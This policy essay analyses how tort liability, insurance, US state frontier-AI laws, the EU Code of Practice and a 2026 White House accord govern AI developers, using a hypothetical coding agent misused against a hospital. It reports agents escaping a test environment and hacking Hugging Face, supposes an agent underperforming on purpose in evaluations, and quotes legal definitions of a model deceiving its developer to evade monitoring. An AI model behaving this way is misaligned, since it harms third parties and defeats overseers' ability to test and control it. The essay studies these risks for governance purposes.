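The most likely claim is *negligence*. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss. Following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owners of a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned the idea into a formula in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

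This test could help the coding agent's developer avoid liability. Suppose better safeguards would lower the yearly chance of major harm from 1 in 1,000 to the company's own limit of 1 in 10,000. If a major incident costs $200 million, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $180,000 a year (0.0009 × $200 million). A developer that refused to spend $1 million on them could argue that it had acted reasonably, even though it had ignored its own limit. The hospital would have a stronger case if it showed that the developer had fallen below industry standards, which courts generally treat as strong evidence of negligence. If the developer had broken a safety law, that could be conclusive.

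The developer would also blame the attacker. Courts usually excuse a defendant if someone else's misuse was unforeseeable, but a company that tests its agent for hacking skill would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee hacking. But some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe's team expects states to disagree about AI too.

Under *product liability*, the hospital would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the loss. Some states also require proof that a safer design was feasible. As of 2024, the few courts that had considered whether software is a product mostly didn't treat it as one unless it was part of a physical object.

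*Strict liability* for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, doesn't require proof of carelessness. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to goods that have left the maker's control. The rule would therefore suit a model that escapes from a laboratory better than one a customer misuses.

| Claim | What the hospital must prove | Main difficulty |
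|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the loss | The developer will blame the attacker |
| Product liability | The agent was a defective product, and the defect caused the loss | The court may decide that software isn't a product |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous, and it caused the loss | Courts are reluctant to extend the rule |

All three require proof of causation. The hospital may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which developer's. The developer's logs might show this, but the hospital generally can't demand them until it has sued.

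### Chatbot makers in court

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that Walters hadn't shown negligence, since OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them.

Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies got further. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Also in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

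By then, Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, as did pressure from regulators and politicians, so the change is only modest evidence that liability makes developers more careful.

Many more claims are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one week in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medication keeping her alive.

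A Florida case is closer to the hospital's. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The coding agent's developer could make a similar argument about an anonymous attacker, but it would be less convincing if the developer's monitors had flagged the attacker's account a week earlier.

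### When an agent breaks in by itself

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. LASST doesn't own the computers the agents entered, but it argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources.

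A Californian law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

The Californian law removes one defence, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. The hacking statute that LASST relies on requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, because they had turned off the agents' cyber guardrails and set tasks that the agents couldn't solve as intended. Knowledge may be the hardest part to prove, since a company can be very careless without knowing that its agents will break into somebody's computers.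 Hugging Face could bring a negligence claim without proving knowledge.

*Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported a suit over the same incident in November. According to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

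The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers stand-alone software, online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*), and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. Chambers' *Defective by design* considers the stronger right to evidence the most significant change. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), requires the court to presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. It also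 lets the court presume a defect or causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

This would solve many of the hospital's problems, but the directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital can't use it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or private data. If a patient died because the emergency department was closed, the family could claim, but patients couldn't claim for the theft of their records alone.

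ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The software company from the earlier example could therefore be liable to the patient's family if it put its own name on the coding agent. It couldn't exclude this liability by contract.

A court would still have to decide whether an agent that helps a criminal is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Customers pay for the coding agent to find vulnerabilities, so the family would probably argue that the defect is in its filters rather than in that ability.

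The directive also seems unlikely to cover a break-in during testing, before the model is on the market. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed calls for such rules to recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act is enough. Regulators can fine a careless developer under the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate anyone the developer has harmed.

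### How strong the incentive is

Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But a court can't take more than the company has, so the company's expected loss is only $20 million. If victims could prove causation only half the time, that loss would fall to $10 million.

| | Expected yearly loss | Yearly benefit of halving the risk |
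|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed | $100 million | $50 million |
| Company, if victims always win | $20 million | $10 million |
| Company, if victims win half the time | $10 million | $5 million |

A safeguard that halved the risk for $30 million a year would clearly be worth the money to society, but the company would spend at least three times as much on it as it saved in liability.

Even this overstates the threat, because a company that had just caused a disaster would probably be worth much less than $20 billion by the time a court ruled. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair. Once the damage exceeds what the company can pay, liability gives it no further reason to limit the damage.

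Liability works better for ordinary harms. A $20 billion company can easily pay a $10 million claim from a hospital, so it has good reason to prevent the harm if it expects to lose in court. The richest developers can also pay for larger disasters. The gap between the damage a developer could cause and what it could pay is widest for a small company with a powerful model.

Tort cases are also slow and expensive. Final judgments can take years or decades, and most claims settle, which leaves other courts with no precedent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims. The federal vaccine injury programme, which compensates people without an ordinary lawsuit, delivers about 85 percent.

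For reasons like these, van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an important but "subsidiary" role. If they had to choose, they would prefer regulation. But tort law already exists where regulation doesn't, can deal with harms regulators didn't anticipate, and is harder for an industry to influence because many courts decide the cases. It can also make regulation more effective, because a company that breaks a safety rule may have to pay victims as well as a fine.

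### Ways to strengthen the incentive

One proposal is *compulsory insurance*. If the company had to hold $100 billion of cover, the insurer would face the full expected loss and would have to charge at least $100 million a year. The cover would ensure that victims could be paid, but the company would become more careful only if better safeguards reduced its premium. If halving the risk cut the premium by $50 million, the $30 million safeguard would pay for itself. If the premium stayed the same, the company would have even less reason to buy the safeguard than it would without insurance.

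The insurer would therefore need to measure the risk. The earlier estimate for the coding agent was uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. With the same uncertainty here, the fair premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion a year.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes *punitive damages* for incidents that do limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still has money. In the example, the company escapes $80 million of the yearly expected loss. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, which makes the chance of a near miss 1 in 100 a year, and each near miss causes $5 million in harm. A court would have to add $8 billion ($80 million ÷ 0.01) to the damages for each near miss to make the company bear that $80 million.

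The company could afford $8 billion, but that is 1,600 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, although it has sometimes taken potential harm into account. The $8 billion figure also depends heavily on a guess about how many near misses occur for every disaster. If there were a hundred, the right amount would be $800 million.

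The third proposal is a *state backstop* like the one for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators bought $60 million of private insurance, the most available at the time, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The industry now provides most of the coverage itself. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a pool. In total, about $16 billion is available, which is also the limit of the operators' liability.

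Kierans and colleagues point out that this arrangement compensates victims quickly, but that the damage can exceed the cap on liability. After a $100 billion AI disaster, victims or taxpayers would have to bear $84 billion. The shared pool may be the most useful part for AI, because it would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' filters. Anthropic has cited careless competitors as a reason to promise less, but in a pool it would have a reason to press them to improve. However, the bill would be split among only a handful of developers, whereas the nuclear industry can spread it over more than 90 reactors.

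### What insurers cover in 2026

Ordinary business insurance is becoming less likely to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, that applies to claims arising from any use of AI. If an AI company's policy had such an exclusion, its directors might personally have to pay a settlement like the Boeing directors'.

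Insurers are understandably cautious because they have little history of AI losses from which to set prices. A single fault in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which an insurer would find much harder to survive than a claim from one customer.

Others sell specialised AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering AI liability insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Limits tend to be in the tens of millions of dollars, which might cover an attack on one hospital but not a widespread one. In late 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, enough for 0.3 percent of the losses in the $100 billion disaster.

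Some specialised insurers tie cover to audits. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, has AI agents tested against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that qualify. But there is little public evidence that frontier developers pay lower premiums after a good audit. The incentive that would make compulsory insurance work is therefore mostly missing for frontier developers, where it matters most.

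Insurers could also be good customers for auditors because they lose money if an audit misses a serious problem, whereas the developer may prefer a lenient auditor, as in Gujarat. An insurer has less incentive to choose a strict auditor if it also earns fees from certifying the agent.

Brundage and colleagues, including two contributors from the AI Underwriting Company, want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions insurers have requested. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. A clear exclusion is at least better than an ambiguous policy, because the software company reselling the coding agent could look for other cover before it needed to make a claim.

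### Documents as evidence of care

Insurers and courts both need a way to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Kierans and colleagues argue that better documentation would help, and that voluntary standards already have some legal force. American courts judge negligence partly by standards and reasonable practice, so a developer that ignores the voluntary NIST framework may have to explain why.

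They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. The coding agent's developer could likewise use its test logs, safety case and record of objections to show that it took reasonable care, even if an attack succeeded. But records can also give false comfort, as happened with the Nimrod and, according to other research they cite, in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

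A developer's safety documents can also be used against it. If a security engineer warned in a memo that the agent was too good at hacking and the company released it anyway, the memo could be the hospital's best evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody write such memos, but without them the agent would be less safe. Courts and legislators could reduce this temptation by treating missing safety records as evidence against the developer, much as the EU directive treats a company's refusal to disclose evidence.

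### Trading oversight for legal protection

Ball thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards for frontier AI. He accepts that a company should usually be liable if its own model escapes from testing and defrauds people, but he objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models.

He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster uses a telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that AI will be at least as widely used, and that almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable, so developers could end up paying for an enormous range of crimes. Lawyers also have a reason to sue whoever has the most money, even if a smaller company did more to cause the harm. He also worries about uncertainty. In the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers struggled to afford or even get insurance, partly because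 nobody could predict what courts would award.

His alternative is a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met one body's standards would receive protection from all tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection for every company that body had certified.

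For the coding agent, whether the hospital could sue would depend on how the failure happened. If the head of product ignored a score above the limit and released the agent anyway, a court might call that reckless and let the hospital sue. If careful testers didn't realise that the agent had underperformed on purpose, the protection would apply. It would probably also apply if the testers had been careless. If the protection applied, the hospital would have a claim only against the anonymous attacker.

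The comparison with telephones is doubtful because a phone line carries a fraudster's voice, while the coding agent finds the vulnerability and writes the attack. The agent's developer also already filters requests, whereas a phone company doesn't filter conversations. Kierans and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that other people cause.

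van der Merwe and colleagues would let legislators protect companies that comply with regulation, but urge caution. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, which gives companies a reason to exceed the rules when the rules fall behind the technology. A certified developer would lose much of that reason until its next yearly audit, and Ball himself notes that companies update their models almost weekly. The threat to revoke a licence may also be hard to carry out. If one private body had certified several leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits because of one company's failure, and the commission might hesitate to do that.

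Developers may accept more oversight if they get protection in return, as Ball proposes. But the vaccine programme he cites also compensates people injured by vaccines, and his outline has no similar fund for victims. A levy on certified developers could pay for one. The hospital could then claim from it without finding the attacker or proving that the developer was careless.

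## How do current laws and accords combine the layers?

A developer can adopt any one layer without the others, and most layers began as voluntary measures, but governments have started to require several at once. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, the European Union began enforcing its own rules in August 2026, and six companies signed an accord with the White House that September. The laws and the accord overlap a good deal on what a developer must do inside the company, but differ much more on who checks the work and what the developer loses if it fails.

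### California: write your own rules and follow them

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down, and liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law with none of those three requirements.

*California SB 53* (2025), a statute included in AGORA's database of AI laws, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and internal governance.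 These subjects cover nearly every layer inside the company, but the company only has to describe what it does about each. For example, it could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. A system card can serve as the report. Frontier developers with lower revenue only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and the supported languages.

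Unusually, SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own rules. If the head of product releases the coding agent when it exceeds a limit in the company's framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The penalty makes the company's promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. It may not apply to limits in any policy other than the framework published under the law.

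A developer can also change its framework before explaining why, because it has 30 days to publish a change and its justification. If the coding agent scored above the limit nine days before launch, the company could raise the limit that afternoon, launch on schedule, and publish the new limit three weeks after customers got the agent. In the meantime, SB 53 would still prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, and an attentive reader might notice the score in the transparency report. This would be harder to do if the framework let only the board approve changes, since bypassing the board would be a violation.

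*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce safety standards for companies, including minimum measures. It also criticises SB 53 as hard to update. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

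### Which incidents a developer must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition matters more than the deadline, and the three states use the same one. It covers four events:

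- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

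The hospital break-in almost certainly meets none of these conditions. One hospital's losses would be far below $1 billion, and nobody lost control of the agent, which did what the attacker wanted. Even if a patient died, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the break-in. If a thief copied the agent's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody got hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

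This definition seems too narrow, though there is a case for a narrow one because a small state office can't investigate every fraud that involves a chatbot. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing laws like SB 53, includes better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs.

The public will learn little from the reports. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because only a handful of large developers exist, a summary vague enough to hide which company it describes may be too vague for the others to learn from.

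SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The security engineer who wrote the memo about the coding agent probably has a job that qualifies, but a warning about a theft from one hospital may not describe a large enough danger.

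### New York's retreat and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter. The first bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The version they passed still barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the resulting amendments in March 2026, and they brought the Act close to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer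 $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers details such as company names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement creates a register rather than a safety licence.

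The more important difference from California is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, oversees the Act. The department can write further rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably require developers to report any theft of model weights without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that New York had dropped. The governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. The delay allows time to build the necessary auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts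 Third-Party Oversight*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains some sensible audit protections. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

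But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The audit is also mainly a compliance check, with no set level of assurance. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the hacking test described in its framework but not check whether an hour was long enough for the test.

State officials may not see the whole audit report either. The developer must send them a redacted copy, and may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. The redactions must protect something like trade secrets, security or public safety, but the developer initially decides what qualifies. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

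### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure their models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show compliance by other means.

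The Code demands more than the American state laws in several respects. Signatories must always assess four named risks, including cyberattacks, so the coding agent's developer couldn't leave out hacking. They must define in advance how much risk is acceptable and may proceed with a model only if its risks are within that limit, although they choose the limit themselves. They must let independent outsiders evaluate the model unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They must also assign separate responsibilities for owning risks, supporting and monitoring that work, providing assurance, and overseeing the whole process, much like the three lines and a board.

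The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only summaries. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. An attack that closed a hospital's emergency department might well count as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

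The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could therefore face a fine of about $1.5 billion in Europe, while California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of that revenue. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use them.

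China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is closer to the general standards for risk management. A national standards committee released the second version in September 2025. It lists risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and matches them with technical and organisational measures. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China's binding requirements are in other rules, such as the 2023 measures that require security assessments for some public generative AI services.

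### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers it sets out:

1. *Controls* that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
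2. *An internal team* that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator* that independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. *An independent committee of the board* that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This is a better set of internal checks than any of the three state laws requires. The external auditor also has a more useful task than an auditor in Illinois, because it has to find out whether the controls work. For the coding agent, that should mean trying to get past the filters.

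The original accord had no deadlines. In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Stan reports that the task force and the six companies then agreed on dates at a meeting in early December.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
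| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

The order of the deadlines is a little strange. Each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee, which should oversee everything else, comes last, and a company only has to "aim" to hold the committee's meeting.

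The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino's account of the accord includes no requirement that the company publish the findings or send them to the government.

### The designs side by side

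| Design | Layers it requires | Who verifies | Who sees the result | What follows a failure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Risk assessment, framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower channel | State officials, mostly from the developer's own reports | The public sees the framework and summaries; the state sees incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Mandatory audit, contracts, liability |
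| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, without the whistleblower channel | An office of the state's financial regulator | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Mandatory audit, contracts, liability |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | The public and the state see a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Contracts, liability |
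| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment, framework, model and incident reports, internal checks, usually outside evaluation | The AI Office and outside evaluators | The AI Office; the public may see summaries | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3 percent of revenue | Compensation for victims, most contract terms |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | None; it recommends measures | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nothing under the framework itself | Every layer, as a duty |
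| White House Accord | Controls, internal team, external audit, board committee; all voluntary | The internal team and an auditor the company hires | The board committee | No penalty | Public framework, incident reports, contracts, liability |

Suppose the head of product ignores the high score and ships the coding agent. In California or New York, the attorney general could seek a fine if the limit was in the right document and somebody told the state. In Illinois, an auditor might report the violation months later. Under the accord, the internal team should tell the board committee, and the company would decide what to do next. Only the European Commission could order the developer to take the agent off the market, and no outsider could stop the launch under any of the American designs.

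### Liability and contracts

All of these designs leave the hospital to recover its own losses. Only the attorneys general can enforce the three state laws, so the hospital can't sue under them, and a fine wouldn't compensate it. California and New York specify that their rules add to a developer's other legal duties, so the hospital keeps its negligence claim. A violation of the safety law might help that claim, but a judge could decide that a law about catastrophes wasn't meant to prevent the theft of one hospital's records.

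None of the designs requires developers to carry insurance, or offers the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes in exchange for private oversight. Legislators may reasonably prefer to leave compensation to the courts, but the fines then have to provide much of the deterrence, and they are too small to do so. If delaying the coding agent for a month would cost $20 million in sales, paying a $1 million fine is cheaper than waiting. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might still deter the company.

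Contracts get even less attention. The state laws require a developer to publish its general restrictions on how people may use a model, but they don't require it to check who its customers are, enforce the restrictions or warn customers when a filter fails. The EU's AI Act does somewhat more by requiring model developers to tell companies that build products on a model about its abilities and limits. A software company that resold the coding agent would therefore know more about it in the EU, but could still be bound by a 12-month liability cap.

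SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could matter for the models with the most dangerous uses, because the military is a customer that can put heavy pressure on a developer, as Anthropic found.

### Should companies police themselves?

The Trump administration thinks AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also welcomed the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

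The best argument for this approach is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while Illinois's audit law, passed in July 2026, won't require an audit until 2028. Companies also know more than legislators about which controls work, and they can replace controls that a new model makes useless.

Supporters of the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading companies also have doubts about it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) calls this path to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Dario Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to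 turn its measures into law. Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police the safety of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Strong competition weakens self-policing. Anthropic loosened its policy partly because it feared that less careful rivals would overtake it. The accord does little to ease that fear, because each company's findings go to its own board. If OpenAI's auditor found that half the filters were broken, neither Anthropic nor the hospital would know.

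### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the governor's expert group, proposed a middle course under the motto "trust but verify". As Singer and colleagues explain, AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows public bodies to check what they say. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

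This seems a good way to learn, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. California officials receive reports, can hear from whistleblowers and can sue over false statements, but the law doesn't empower them to test the coding agent, inspect the developer's security or interview its testers. Singer and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53, and want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. The report discloses that two of its writers have since moved to bodies with a direct interest in the subject, California's Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

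### Mandatory federal audits

Others want Congress to require audits. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July.

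The bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) would require risk management frameworks, model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its sponsors say it would concentrate oversight on a handful of companies and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

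OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to prefer one national rule to separate state rules, though that doesn't make the audits a bad idea.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to start again.

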